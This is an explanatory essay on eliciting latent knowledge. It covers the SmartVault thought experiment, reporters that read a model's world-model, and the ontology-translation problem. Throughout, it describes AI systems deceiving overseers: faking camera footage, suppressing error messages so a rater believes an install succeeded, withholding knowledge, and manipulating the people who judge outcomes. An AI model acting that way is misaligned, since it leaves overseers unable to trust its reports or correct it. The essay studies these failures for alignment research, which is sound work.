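# Reading Human-Value Judgements from a Model's Own World-Model, and Whether It Removes the Incentive to Deceive

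## The problem: a plan that looks good on camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. A trained model may hold information that its developers lack. The problem is to train the model to answer questions about this information honestly, including questions whose answers nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Whether a fact is latent depends on who is asking. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) count a fact as latent for someone who cannot observe it directly and can at most infer it from other things.

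One family of proposals adds a reporter to the model, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions in terms people care about, such as whether anyone was harmed. People could then judge a plan by what the model represents as its consequences, rather than by how those consequences look from outside. Proponents hope this leaves the system with less to gain from deceiving its overseers.

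### The SmartVault

Christiano and his co-authors use an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators (devices that move, lock or block things). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner has an AI system operate them.

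The system is built around the predictor, a model trained to take the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecast what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. People, collectively called the overseer, watch and rate the forecast videos, and the developers train another model to imitate these ratings. The planner, a search procedure, runs through many action sequences, gets a forecast and a rating for each, and sends the one with the best rating to the actuators.

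A person can follow some action sequences, but many of the useful ones are far too complicated. The arrangement copes with this because the overseer only has to recognise a good result, not understand the plan. Relying on the overseer's judgement of results makes the design attractive, but it is also why the design fails.

Suppose the search finds two plans. In the first, the vault stops the thief and the diamond stays on its pedestal. In the second, the thief takes the diamond, but the camera still shows one because the plan has put a fake picture in front of the lens. Let v(a) be the forecast video for plan a, and H(v) the overseer's rating of video v. The planner looks for the plan with the highest H(v(a)). Events in the room affect this score only through v, and the two videos look the same, so both plans get the same score even though the diamond is gone in the second.

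A good plan might keep the diamond safe nine times out of ten, while a picture over the lens shows a diamond every time. Once the ratings reflect those odds, the fake doesn't just tie with the honest plan but scores higher. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the ARC report, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera. A system trained on the overseer's ratings can then score higher by helping the thief than by stopping him, even if it could easily stop him.

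Sensor tampering means changing what the instruments show without changing the situation they are meant to show. It need not involve the camera. Christiano and colleagues list several variants for a camera that watches people instead of a diamond: the data may not come from the camera, the camera may work perfectly but point at a moving picture, or the people on screen may be actors trained to look happy. In each variant, the footage could have shown almost anything, and it looks normal only because somebody made it look that way. In the SmartVault, the search produces normal-looking footage by keeping the plans whose footage rates well and dropping the rest.

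OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an earlier, real case on a small scale. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a simulated agent learned from their choices. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

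### What the predictor has to represent

Once something covers the lens, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room. To forecast the faked footage correctly, the predictor has to represent both that the camera has stopped showing the room and what it will show instead. Christiano and colleagues infer from this that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering.

A correct forecast in the faked case doesn't by itself show that the predictor represents the theft. Most footage of the vault shows a diamond, so a predictor that always forecast a diamond would also get this case right. But it would be wrong whenever a thief took the diamond in front of a working camera. A predictor that is right about both kinds of plan must compute something that differs between them. Similarly, one of the informal signs of knowledge that the ARC report relies on is a feature of the model's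 computation that correlates robustly with the fact in question, where this correlation partly explains why the model predicts well.

The report does not formally define knowledge and keeps to cases it treats as clear without a definition. Its argument also covers only facts that affect the forecast. If some harm would never affect the footage, a model trained only to predict footage has no need to represent it, and no reporter could read it from the model.

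When the information exists, it is stored as numbers. A neural network computes in layers, each turning one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are called activations. The latent state is the set of internal values that encode the model's estimate of what is happening. In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe in most detail, the latent state is a vector of numbers, z. The predictor uses the earlier footage and the proposed actions to produce a probability distribution over z, then draws a sample from it and generates the later footage from that sample.

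Several output stages, or "heads", can share one network. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a chess program with one head rewarded when black wins and another rewarded when white wins, both using the same learned chess knowledge. In the SmartVault, one head turns the latent state into video. A reporter can be a second head, which takes the same latent state and a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and returns an answer. The reporter can then reuse the predictor's computation about what is happening in the vault.

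The reporter has to translate the network's representation of the vault into human concepts. A person thinks about the vault in terms of diamonds, thieves and cameras. Such a set of concepts and relations is called an ontology, and training on video doesn't force a network to organise its activations around the human one. In *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement that accompanied the publication, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

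### Why more cameras are an incomplete answer

Better instruments often solve this problem. The white lines solved it for OpenAI's grasping task. Friedl and colleagues give a historical example of a better instrument making a latent fact observable. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope. Christiano and colleagues also think it sensible to install many independent sensors, including cameras pointed at one another.

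Each added sensor makes tampering harder, but the overseer still scores the plan by what the sensors show, so a plan that fools all of them gets full marks. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) includes a small version of this problem in code. The vault is a list of objects, and three measurements describe it: the greatest shine of any object, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, while the code that should protect the vault has altered the other two measurements. All three measurements therefore come out positive, even though the diamond is gone.

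Sending a person to look faces the same objection, because an inspector is one more sensor. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the system incapacitates the inspectors and writes their report.

More data also doesn't always mean more understanding. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates by camera and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and streams both feeds to a human operator. The operator receives every LiDAR point but cannot interpret them. The drone's model may therefore contain much better information about the shapes and distances of nearby objects than the operator can get from the same data.

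Christiano and colleagues have two further reasons for not relying on sensors. First, they want a method that works even in the worst case, and we could only learn by trying whether enough sensors would hold against a very capable planner. Second, they think it is dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They also argue that refusing to build systems that choose plans nobody understands may not avoid the problem, because such systems may be very effective, in which case somebody will probably build them anyway.

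### Three places where deception can arise

"Deception" can refer to quite different faults in a system of this kind, and the differences matter for what a reporter could achieve.

The planner in the SmartVault story is a search procedure that maximises ratings, so it will pick plans that fool people whenever those plans rate best, even without any intent to deceive. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human ratings train a system's behaviour directly. RLHF has no separate planner, but training also favours whatever rates well. The paper defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require intent either.

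For any course of events, let G be its true value and G_obs the value a human rater expects after seeing only part of it. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference policy if it raises both the average overestimation error and the average G_obs. Lang and colleagues compare a policy that maximizes average G_obs but not average G with a reference policy that maximizes average G but not average G_obs. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same observations, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification", or both. Overjustification means giving up true value so that the rater underestimates the policy less.

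The paper's running example is an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. When the log contains nothing about a package, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training favours it. The paper calculates how suspicious the rater must be before training stops favouring hiding, and the simulated assistant changed its behaviour at exactly that threshold. In a companion example, however, suspicion causes a different problem, because a rater who doubts that a silent log means success pushes the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

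A different fault can lie in the reporter, and it too can arise in a system with no aims of its own. People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer. On those questions, a reporter that works out what the overseer would believe (a human simulator) scores the same as one that faithfully translates the latent state (a direct translator). Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct.

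Finally, the problem may come from the predictor itself. Training might produce a model that searches for ways to reach some goal and could have a reason to hide what it represents. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside, saying that it could prove straightforward once the translation problem is solved or could contain most of the difficulty. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) addresses the closely related worry that a capable but misaligned model might withhold whatever its overseer is unlikely to discover independently. AI companies increasingly delegate work that is hard to verify, such as cyberdefence and alignment research. Natural examples of such withholding are limited, so researchers mostly study models in which they have implanted a secret or locked an ability behind a password.

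Fixing one of these faults does not necessarily fix the others. If the reporter's answers only match what people would believe, scoring plans by those answers restores the planner's original incentive to tamper, even when the predictor is a plain forecasting model that conceals nothing. An honest reporter trained on a cooperative predictor may fail on a predictor that disguises its latent state. A more suspicious overseer may prevent some plans from being rewarded, but does not make the reporter translate better.

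### The claim to be tested

The argument for a reporter is that it changes how the system scores plans. In the original SmartVault, the score is H(v(a)), a function of the video. With a reporter, the overseer asks the reporter about the latent state that plan a leads to, and the answers determine the score. A photograph over the lens changes the video, but the latent state still encodes the theft. If the reporter translates that state correctly, the plan scores as badly as an open robbery, so adding the photograph doesn't improve its score. Christiano and colleagues expect that developers could then keep the same powerful search "without incentivizing our AI to undermine our sensors". Proposals for belief-based rewards use a similar idea, computing an agent's reward from its belief state instead of its raw observations.

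The claim is that the planner gains nothing by fooling people once plans are scored by what the model represents instead of by what people see. This depends on the reporter being right about the plans the planner finds, many of which will be unlike anything in the reporter's training. The planner still searches for the highest score, so a plan that leads the reporter to a wrong but favourable answer would score as well as the photograph once did.

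## What the reporter is asked: facts, values, or whom to trust

Some questions make it easier than others for a planner to find a plan that draws a wrong but favourable answer. Anyone standing in the vault could settle "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" by looking. "Is this a good outcome?" is harder, because two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about it. Developers could build a human-value reporter to answer either kind of question. They could also use its factual answers to work out whose judgement to rely on later.

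A "human-valued judgement" can come from a trained function, from the people who oversee the system now, or from people they would be willing to become. Let z(a) be the latent state for plan a. In direct scoring, a learned function S turns this state into a number, S(z(a)), which the planner maximises. With narrow questions, people judge the plan by the reporter's answer, R(q, z(a)), to each question q. In delegation, people use such answers only to compare possible future versions of themselves and choose the ones they would trust, and the judgement of those future people determines the plan's score. Christiano and colleagues call this indirect normativity.

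### Scoring the latent state directly

Developers can add a scorer as one more head on the predictor's network and train it on episodes that people have rated. Some researchers who expect advanced AI to learn roughly as brains do call such a component a thought assessor. It is a small predictor that learns to anticipate one signal. It has access to everything in the world-model, including variables that match nothing in the raw input. In a person, merely deciding to eat a sweet would raise the output of an assessor that predicts a sweet taste. The scorer compresses a complicated state into a number that a simple rule can act on.

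Developers could also attach value to a concept the model already has. A model that has learned from human language probably has some concept of "human flourishing". They could look for the activations that appear when someone in a video says those words, and score plans by how strongly they produce the same activations. They would then have to check that the activations encode flourishing and not just a person saying "flourishing". Even the right concept combines associations, such as health, friendship and freedom, which mostly occur together in ordinary life. An unusual plan may bring some without the others, and its score would then depend on the relative weights of these associations, which nobody chose.

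John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* outlines this approach. Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal computations represent. With good enough interpretability tools, developers would find the model's internal concept for the target they want, find its internal search process, and rewire the search to aim at that concept. This assumes that the model contains a general search process that can take different goals, and that different learners tend to form the same basic concepts (the natural abstractions hypothesis). In the SmartVault, the planner is a separate program that maximises whatever score it receives, so the first assumption holds by construction and the hard part is finding the concept.

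Wentworth expects this step to be more like writing out the target in the model's internal vocabulary than picking a concept from a list. The method leaves open which target to choose, but he guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

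One commenter on the post objects that efficient search depends on shortcuts learned for a particular goal. If someone retargeted the chess program Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for winning and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use. A partial answer elsewhere in the discussion is that some shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with any route through a maze. A planner with a new target might therefore still work, but less well than one whose shortcuts suit its goal.

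### Values refer to things in a person's own model

Direct scoring also assumes that the latent state contains something for the score to track. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why it may not. In its opening example, which applies the SmartVault's problem to whole worlds, an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person marks down a world with a genocide only if the pictures show it, for instance in a news broadcast. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

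The post models a person as an agent that makes observations O and has a causal model of the world with variables X. The agent's utility u(X) depends mostly on variables it never observes, such as whether other people are happy. It can only act on its estimate, the expected value of u(X) given O, but it wants u(X) itself to be high. For example, someone can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. The agent also doesn't need to compute every variable it values, which is how people can care about strangers they will never think about.

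A scorer that respects these values would need a translation f from the predictor's latent state to the person's variables, so that S(z) = u(f(z)). The pointers problem is to specify f by saying which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what makes a correspondence correct. There is probably an answer for trees, because they recur all over the Earth and examining one gives information about others, so a very different mind would also have reason to represent them. But a person might want ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in a latent state corresponds to what this person wants.

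Wentworth concludes that an AI trying to help may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but that the things the person values may not be defined in a better one. Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid this, because some actions don't fit into their model. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world.

Much of what the SmartVault's owner cares about, such as diamonds, thieves and living people, consists of real patterns, and representing them should help a model predict well. A reporter that answers questions only about such things still needs the part of f that covers them, but it can leave out the parts that may not exist.

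### Narrow questions and their border cases

Christiano and colleagues call elicitation "narrow" when the question already means something to the person who asks it, and its right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They consider "How good are the consequences of action A?" far outside this scope. The reporter doesn't have to teach people new concepts, and they accept that important events may happen that people have no way to ask about.

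People need the answers to such questions to explain why the footage looks normal. The ordinary explanation is that the system kept people safe, they went on living their lives, and working sensors recorded it. The reporter must let people tell this history apart from every other that would produce the same footage, but if the ordinary explanation is false, the reporter doesn't have to describe what happened instead.

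Suppose the camera shows someone who looks just like the person who was there yesterday. The ordinary explanation is that this is the same person, and people change little from one day to the next. But someone may instead have kidnapped the original and substituted a doppelganger. In that case the reporter must not say that this is the same person. It could even attribute the resemblance to chance, which would be a useless explanation but would still let the owner know that the ordinary one is false.

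The replaced chair tests what happens when the model has no concept of a lasting object. The AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields. If a person asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, and nobody has touched it, the AI should still answer yes, because "the same chair" is the person's explanation of why it looks the same. If somebody has swapped the chair for an identical one, it is plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If somebody replaced the chair one small piece at a time, philosophers could argue about whether it is still the same chair, but the claim that nothing happened to it is false either way. The person can avoid that argument by asking why the chair looks the same.

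A similar approach helps with concepts that are partly mistaken. If people think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern people use the word for. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the reporter should say it wasn't miasma. But they wouldn't count a failure here against a method, because the human concept is too vague to give unambiguous answers.

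The case of machines in neurons shows the limit of narrow questions. Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. If she asks why he said 7, the reporter may answer "randomness", because she had no better explanation to begin with and doesn't understand the chemistry of neurons any better than she understands the machines. Then she asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". Alice already has an explanation for this answer, which is that he learned it in school. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, that explanation is false, and it would be wrong for the reporter to give it.

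So the reporter has to flag interference that breaks an explanation people already have, but it can ignore interference with anything they regard as noise. This makes the task much easier, though it could also let someone influence people through the noise.

### Why narrow answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers suffice for deploying powerful AI safely. They compare a good future to the diamond in the vault. An AI system doesn't have to know what the best long-run future would be, because it can protect people and give them space to grow wiser and settle the hard questions later. This only works if people don't lose too much by waiting. If other AI systems compete for resources in the meantime, people could lose the chance to carry out whatever they eventually decide. The argument therefore also assumes that a system can acquire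 "flexible influence" on people's behalf while keeping them safe, and that keeping them safe is relatively easy.

The next premise is that as long as things go well, it is clear whether people are alive and healthy. If this becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong, so people can reject the plan without knowing the correct answer in the borderline case. This rule is sensible for a cautious overseer, but it would also reject beneficial changes that blurred the line, such as a radical alteration of the human body. The paper accepts that AI systems would do the basics for now and leave such choices to later generations.

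The remaining premise is that people who live in safety will come to judge better than people do today. Delegation depends on this premise most heavily, because it lets those people decide.

### How delegation turns facts into a score

The model is considering many plans, and each leads to a possible future. Most of these futures contain people whom the owner could trust to decide on the owner's behalf, usually later versions of the owner. Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure for a simple world without chance:

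1. The owner asks narrow questions about what happens to each candidate over the next 24 hours, such as whether they have eaten, whether anyone has hurt them, and whether they really are who they appear to be.
2. From all the candidates in all the futures, the owner picks a favourite, D₁.
3. D₁ picks a favourite, D₂, from the same set of futures, also by asking the model questions. D₁ doesn't exist yet, so the system relies on the model's prediction of what D₁ would say.
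4. D₂ picks D₃, and the chain continues for a long time.
5. The system takes the action that the final delegate would like best, according to the model.

The candidates for D₁ might be "me tomorrow if the system locks the door" and "me tomorrow if it doesn't". If one of them has missed a meal, the owner would tend to prefer the other. The owner never has to work out the long-run effects of locking the door. The owner may also choose someone else, such as a person who would decide more wisely, and a delegate may even choose a machine.

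The procedure assumes that safety takes few resources and that waiting is acceptable. It also requires that the people in the chain be basically reasonable and that the AI be able to do basic reasoning about what they want. Small errors could add up from one delegate to the next. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk essentially unavoidable, since anyone who makes choices today also shapes the person who will choose tomorrow. This is a fair reply to the charge that delegation is unusually fragile, but it gives no independent reason to think that the chain ends somewhere good, which the report says is "not at all clear".

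Nobody can predict in detail what people will think many steps from now, but the authors argue that the system needs to know very little about it. The system can work out that future people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, and it can plan accordingly, using the same reasoning a power-seeking AI would use for its own ends.

Several technical difficulties remain. When outcomes depend on chance, the owner has to choose between probability distributions over delegates, and it is unclear how to combine the delegates' opinions. A delegate may find that there is no food for the night and wish that the system had acted differently earlier. The model must also answer conditional questions, such as what the owner would say next week if the system did one thing now and another later. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether it is reasonable to expect this of the model. They offer the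 definition as an illustration of how narrow answers could guide a powerful system, not as a finished design.

### The paperclip advertisement

A person looking at tomorrow's version of themselves can see that this version has eaten and hasn't been shot, but may not see that a clever conversation has pushed it towards views they would now reject. Narrow questions don't reveal this kind of influence, because people cannot tell it apart from the ordinary influences of daily life.

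Christiano and colleagues give the example of a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and picks a ten-second advertisement to show one viewer. Five years later, after nothing that looks like coercion, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them. If the viewer's considered opinion determines the score, this future scores very well, and the system has no reason to warn anyone about the advertisement.

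One response would be to build a more ambitious reporter that could report whether something the viewer would disapprove of had influenced them. The authors doubt that the methods in their report could achieve this. Their proposal relies instead on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it. Before seeing any advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference among the many that might appear, so the futures that follow from them look equally good. In almost all of these futures, the viewer ends up thinking that a world devoted to paperclips is bad. The system should therefore average the viewer's verdicts across these futures, so that the verdict from the one in which the viewer is converted counts for very little.

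The averaging also gives the system less to gain from making future people easy to please. A related rule in the report separates the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it, so a system cannot improve a future's score by lowering its inhabitants' standards.

This reply requires the model to work out what would have happened otherwise. That is fairly easy when the alternatives are the system's own plans, which it compares anyway. But the marketer chose this advertisement, so the model must work out what else the marketer might have done. A weaker model may represent that such people exist but be unable to work out their options. Christiano and colleagues hope that abstract reasoning about an adversary would then be enough, and say that this may require something beyond a solution to ELK.

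Averaging can also give the wrong answer when the unusual future is the healthy one. If people stayed sane only in the air they are used to, and most other mixtures of gases slowly drove them mad without obvious symptoms, averaging over many possible atmospheres would make madness look like the normal result of human reflection. The authors would therefore treat the average only as a presumption, which a good argument could override, such as the argument that one atmosphere is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They refuse to give the same weight to whatever would happen by default, because the default may already include somebody's manipulation. Someone still has to judge which arguments are good enough to override the average, and averaging was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

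### Three futures for the SmartVault

Suppose the reporter is honest and the planner has found three plans. In the first, the vault guards the diamond. In the second, a thief takes the diamond and a picture covers the camera lens. In the third, the vault guards the diamond, but the system also shows the owner a message it picked from a thousand equally pleasant ones. Because of this message, the owner decides five years later that the thief should have the diamond and hands it over.

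| Future | Direct scoring | Narrow questions about the next day | Delegation along a single chain | Delegation with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond guarded | High | 1 | High | High |
| Camera faked | Low if S tracks the diamond; high if S tracks a convincing picture | 0 | Low | Low |
| Owner manipulated | High if S tracks the owner's contentment; lower if S tracks the owner's present wishes | 1 | High if the chain runs through the manipulated owner | Low |

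Under direct scoring, the results depend on which concept S has learned, and the score alone isn't enough to identify that concept. The narrow questions are "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", "Is the camera showing the room?" and "Has anyone harmed or replaced the owner?" Their answers expose the faked camera, but they are the same for the guarded diamond and the manipulated owner.

The owner could ask a question that is still narrow but about a later date, such as "Who has the diamond in five years?" The honest answer is that the thief has it, as a gift from the owner. The owner then knows that they will change their mind, but not whether to trust the change. They may have learned something important by then.

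The averaged score counts each of the thousand possible owners as +1 if they approve of the gift and −1 if they object. If only the one who saw the chosen message approves, the average is (1 − 999)/1000 = −0.998, and the plan fails. But the average would be just as low if that message contained a sound argument that the other 999 owners never heard. If the argument is that the thief legally owns the diamond, another narrow question can settle the matter, but no narrow question can settle a moral argument about who deserves it.

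## Translating between two models of the world

Even the narrowest of these questions, "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", uses the owner's concepts, and the predictor may have no single variable for a diamond or a pedestal. A person and a model have an ontology mismatch when they represent the same world in terms that don't match. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of the model's ontology correspond to given human concepts.

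Christiano and colleagues studied a simplified form of the problem. They assumed that the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model and that this model corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main task is to work out how the two correspond. They were very unsure whether this task makes up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%. They thought much of the rest came from predictors that develop goal-directed processes of their own.

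### Two Bayes nets

A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. For each variable, the net gives the probability of each value under every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In a small net for the vault, an arrow might run from "thief enters" to "location of the diamond", and two more from "location of the diamond" and "lens covered" to "what the camera shows". Inference is using the net to revise the probabilities of the other variables after learning the value of one.

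In Christiano and colleagues' test case, the predictor uses a Bayes net. It fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the planned actions, computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and outputs the part that concerns the later footage. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values, so it records which values tend to occur together. Any tampering that the predictor expects must appear in this distribution. The people who write the training answers also have a Bayes net, with different variables. They watch the footage, infer what probably happened, and answer from the variables that the question concerns.

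A real network will be much messier than a Bayes net. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that it might use rough shortcuts, or different methods for different situations. But the paper argues that some predictors could plausibly reason like a Bayes net at least some of the time, and a training method meant for the worst case has to work for those too. It also suggests that messiness would, if anything, make honest reporting harder. This justifies using the simple case to look for failures, but the case provides little evidence about how often they would occur in practice.

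In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the desired reporter computes each variable h in the human net as h = f(z), where z is the predictor's latent state. It then answers the question from the human variables, as a person would. In the paper's example, the person has one variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The function goes through the points, finds the diamond, and looks up which value of the person's variable covers that point.

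When the predictor is unsure where the diamond is, the function can add up probabilities. Suppose the predictor gives these figures for the end of some plan:

| Position of the diamond | Probability | Within the vault's walls? |
|---|---|---|
| On the pedestal | 0.62 | Yes |
| On the floor beside the pedestal | 0.05 | Yes |
| Just inside the door | 0.13 | Yes |
| In the access tunnel | 0.12 | No |
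| In the street | 0.06 | No |
| In another country | 0.02 | No |

The diamond can only be in one place, so the probability that it is in the vault is 0.62 + 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.80. If the plan also covers the lens, the predictor may assign a 99% probability to the footage showing a diamond on the pedestal. That probability isn't part of the sum, so the reporter's answer is still 0.80.

The diamond's position is not always enough to determine whether the owner would call it safe, because a diamond just inside the door may be in a robber's pack. The function then also needs the pack's position and the probability of each combination of the two positions. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.12 to the diamond being just inside the door with the pack closed around it. The reporter should move that 0.12 from "inside the SmartVault" to "inside a robber's pack", which leaves 0.68 for "inside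 the SmartVault". It could not calculate the 0.12 from the separate probabilities of the two positions. If the diamond is at the door with probability 0.13 and the pack is there with probability 0.30, the probability that both are there could be anything from 0 to 0.13.

The sums are easy to do once someone has supplied the function. But a developer with a trained network has no list of which variable stands for which point, and has to find the function using only the network and the answers people can give.

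### Kinds of mismatch

In the textbook case, people think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while the AI's model represents the world as atoms. Many arrangements of atoms correspond to one human description, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal", so translating from the AI's model to the human one loses detail. Christiano and colleagues find this a useful picture but don't think such a deep physical mismatch is very likely.

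Finer descriptions also raise questions about where a concept ends. If someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch, it isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues treat this like the replaced chair, and propose that people ask why there is a strawberry on the plate. The usual explanation is that it came from a strawberry plant, which grew from another plant's seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A strawberry that a machine assembled has a different history, and the reporter's answer can include that difference without settling whether it is a real strawberry.

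A model may also use higher-level concepts that people lack. The paper gives the example of an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any one person believes or wants. Translation then has to add detail instead of removing it. If the model represents only that a third of a town will believe a rumour, the answer about any one resident is a probability of about one third, unless the model can work out more. The paper argues that translation is still possible, since a good predictor should also forecast what individual people say, but it raises the concern that training would then produce a reporter that imitates people's answers.

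They worried most about mismatches where the model's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not look like concepts to a person. Their evidence was the language models of 2021, which contained some recognisable structures and many unrecognisable ones. They thought it possible that the models mostly used human concepts that researchers had yet to find. But they also thought it possible that some of the models' reasoning had no short explanation in human terms, and that more capable models would be harder to understand.

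Sometimes the human concept is wrong. For example, a person might explain illness by miasma, or bad air, where the AI represents viruses. Suppose the human net has arrows from "miasma" to three things: several people in one room falling ill, a foul smell, and fewer new cases when someone opens a window. A function that sets "miasma" to yes whenever there is airborne virus in the room gets the illness and the window right, but people who rely on it will expect a smell. A function that tracks foul air gets the smell right and the illness wrong. No function makes all three arrows correct, because nothing reliably causes all three effects. The answer Christiano and colleagues want about the sick party guests fits the function that tracks the virus, but they regard the exact rule as a question for philosophy rather than machine learning. The pointers problem includes the extreme case, in which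 nothing in the world corresponds to the concept.

### Earlier versions of the problem

Researchers first described the problem for an agent that changes its own ontology. Designers may define an agent's goal in terms of the states or objects in its current model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan. Peter de Blanc called this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

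Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, reduces the problem to describing a program, with unlimited computing power, that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. This simple goal avoids the difficulty of explaining complex human values to a machine, but the ontology problem remains. Suppose the programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects, and the system later discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic object called carbon. A chemist could easily say that a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons, but the programmers would have to write a rule for finding carbon in the new model before they knew what the new theory would be.

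In the SmartVault, the predictor and the owner have different ontologies at the same time. In both settings, someone has to connect an old concept to the variables of a new model.

People may not be able to avoid translation by learning to think in the predictor's terms. Christiano and colleagues consider a speculative method that searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would most improve people's predictions. In the worst case, the best net has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could forecast the footage very well but could no longer use it to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

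The paper compares this to receiving the code of a simulation that runs our universe, along with the program that renders it as video. Discovering the rules might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch the simulation run, find the parts that correspond to everyday things, and perhaps finish in a few years. The right correspondence might then seem obvious. But the paper seeks a procedure people could use to recognise it for any net they were given, and it doesn't provide one.

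### Do good models share concepts?

Under the natural abstractions hypothesis, any good model of the world has to contain something like the human concepts, which would make the correspondence easier to recognise. Wentworth's plan to retarget a model's search also relies on this hypothesis. His work with David Lorell on "natural latents" gives the idea a mathematical form by describing conditions under which a variable in one model must be a function of a variable in another.

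The simplest version uses two cameras, A and B, and two models that assign the same probabilities to what the cameras show. One model has a variable M that explains everything the two pictures have in common. For someone who knows M, seeing picture A gives no further information about picture B. The other model has a variable R that can be worked out from picture A alone, and also from picture B alone. It follows that M determines R:

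1. For a fixed value of M, the two pictures are independent.
2. The value of R worked out from picture A is therefore independent of the value worked out from picture B.
3. These two values are always equal, and independent quantities can only always be equal if neither of them varies.
4. So R has a single value for each value of M.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. If each model has a natural latent for the same pictures, the two latents can be translated into each other. Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so the translation is approximate too.

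While both cameras work, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is close to being such a variable, because the owner can read it from either picture. That is a good reason to expect a capable predictor to represent it somehow. But if a thief covers both lenses with the same photograph, the pictures still agree, and the shared variable is then "both cameras show a diamond". A scale under the pedestal wouldn't help if the thief had put a rock on it. The argument also assumes that the two models make the same predictions, but people consult the predictor because it predicts some things better than they do. Shared concepts therefore seem most secure in ordinary conditions, and the planner may look for plans that break them.

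### Why fitting the answers does not fix the meaning

Even if the predictor contains the right concept, training still has to connect the word "diamond" to it. The training signal consists of questions and people's answers, and many different connections would fit all those answers.

A small predictor with ten yes-or-no variables has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. If people label 100 of these states as "diamond present" or "diamond absent", 2^924 different functions agree with every label, because each of the other 924 states could be labelled either way. Most of these functions are arbitrary, and a preference for simple functions would remove them, but some simple ones would remain. If there was a diamond on the pedestal in every training case where the scale showed a weight, a function that reads the predictor's variable for weight fits the labels as well as one that reads its variable for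 the diamond. The two functions give different answers only when someone swaps the diamond for a rock. More labels can distinguish the functions if people can recognise the swap, but not if the plan also hides the swap from people.

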